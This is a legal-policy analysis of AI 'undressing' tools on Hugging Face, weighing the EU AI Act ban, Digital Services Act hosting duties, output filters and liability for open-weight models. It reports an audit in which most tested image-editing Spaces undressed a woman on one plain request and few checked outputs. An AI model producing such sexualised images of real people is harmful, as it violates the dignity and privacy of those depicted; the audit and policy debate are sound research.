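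Researchers asked popular image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, in one plain sentence, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven of the top nine did so, while Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found signs of output checking in only 3% of the audited Spaces, although Hugging Face's own policies prohibit such pictures.

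The EU ban covers AI systems, and a Space with an interface is a system in the Act's sense. The ban can therefore apply to these tools, despite the argument, reported by Stan, that it will miss them because they are not apps. The person who built the Space can be its provider, at least if there is a commercial activity behind it. The practical difficulty is finding that person. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that, after the audit, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

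A filter would make relatively few mistakes on these tools because misuse is so common. Of the requests that AI Forensics monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is about 61% of all requests. If 6,000 of 10,000 requests were of this kind, a filter that caught 95% of them and blocked 1% of the rest would stop 5,700 and wrongly block 40 others. Some of the 5,700 may be lawful because they concern invented people or pictures outside the ban. Even so, the case for an output filter is far stronger here than for a general chatbot, where nearly all requests are harmless.

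The AI Act's ban may not apply directly to a site that only stores other people's models, because the site probably does not place them on the market, but the Digital Services Act does apply. Its definition of illegal content covers information that breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity", which should include a model that nobody may lawfully supply. Once the site learns of such a model, it has to remove it quickly or lose the hosting exemption from liability.

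Some models need little investigation because a site can recognise their purpose from the name and description. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models explicitly designed to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, with file names that make this clear. A site can also recognise an exact copy of a file it has already removed, much as the Court allowed for Facebook. If Civitai had shared the fingerprints of the models it banned, Hugging Face could have compared new uploads with them, although a slightly altered file would no longer match.

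A duty to test every stored model for what it might generate would be much harder to justify. The site would have to run millions of models and make an independent assessment of whether each one's safeguards were adequate. The duty would also conflict with the ban on general monitoring, at least under the definition that treats any search of all users' content as general.

### Should the rules go further?

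In an October 2026 audit for the think tank Agora Digital, Shultz and colleagues called for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They also want hosts, app stores, payment providers and domain registrars to have due diligence duties, backed by liability on the British "failure to prevent" model. British law uses this model for bribery and fraud. It makes a company liable for an offence committed on its behalf unless the company had suitable procedures to prevent it. Shultz and colleagues argue that the present rules act only after the harm and depend on victims to find and report the images.

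Their criticism is convincing for small sites, which the strictest EU duties do not cover. A victim also cannot report a picture on a stranger's computer. Civitai's decision shows that payment companies can change a site's behaviour, though the models soon reappeared elsewhere. A duty that applied to only one site or one type of company would probably lead people to move the files again.

Critics of further regulation can argue that open weights are valuable for research. Scientists can examine a downloaded model's parameters, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version and test safeguards without a company's permission. *Deep Ignorance* is safety research that depends on full access to models. Article 13 of the Charter protects scientific research, and a rule that discouraged developers from publishing weights would affect research unrelated to sexual images.

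Another argument for open weights is competition, since a small company can build a product on them without training its own model or depending on a larger rival's hosted service. A clinic can also use them to keep patients' data on its own computers. The 2026 regulation exempts suppliers of most open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, from the written agreements it requires between companies in the supply chain of high-risk systems. Operators of hosted services could reply that they have to pay for filters and risk heavy fines, while an open model can produce the same pictures without either. That is a fair complaint, but it supports duties on those who run and distribute such models more than it supports a ban on publishing weights.

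The freedom to conduct a business, in Article 16 of the Charter, limits how far lawmakers can go. In UPC Telekabel, the Court accepted an open-ended blocking order partly because the company could avoid penalties by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps. A developer that was liable for everything strangers did with its weights would have no such defence, and could avoid the risk only by not publishing them. Such liability would probably breach the Charter for ordinary image models, since lawmakers could instead place milder duties on developers, hosting sites and people who adapt models.

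The answer could differ for a model that gave its users a new and very dangerous ability, such as designing a virus. The possible harm would be far greater, and no later measure could undo the release. Lawmakers could justify a duty to withhold the weights if they showed that people could not already get the same help from downloadable models. That is hard to show for sexual images, because capable image models have been freely available since 2022. For these images, the "failure to prevent" approach that Shultz and colleagues propose for companies in the supply chain is easier to defend than strict liability for developers, because a company that took suitable precautions would not be liable for what others did.
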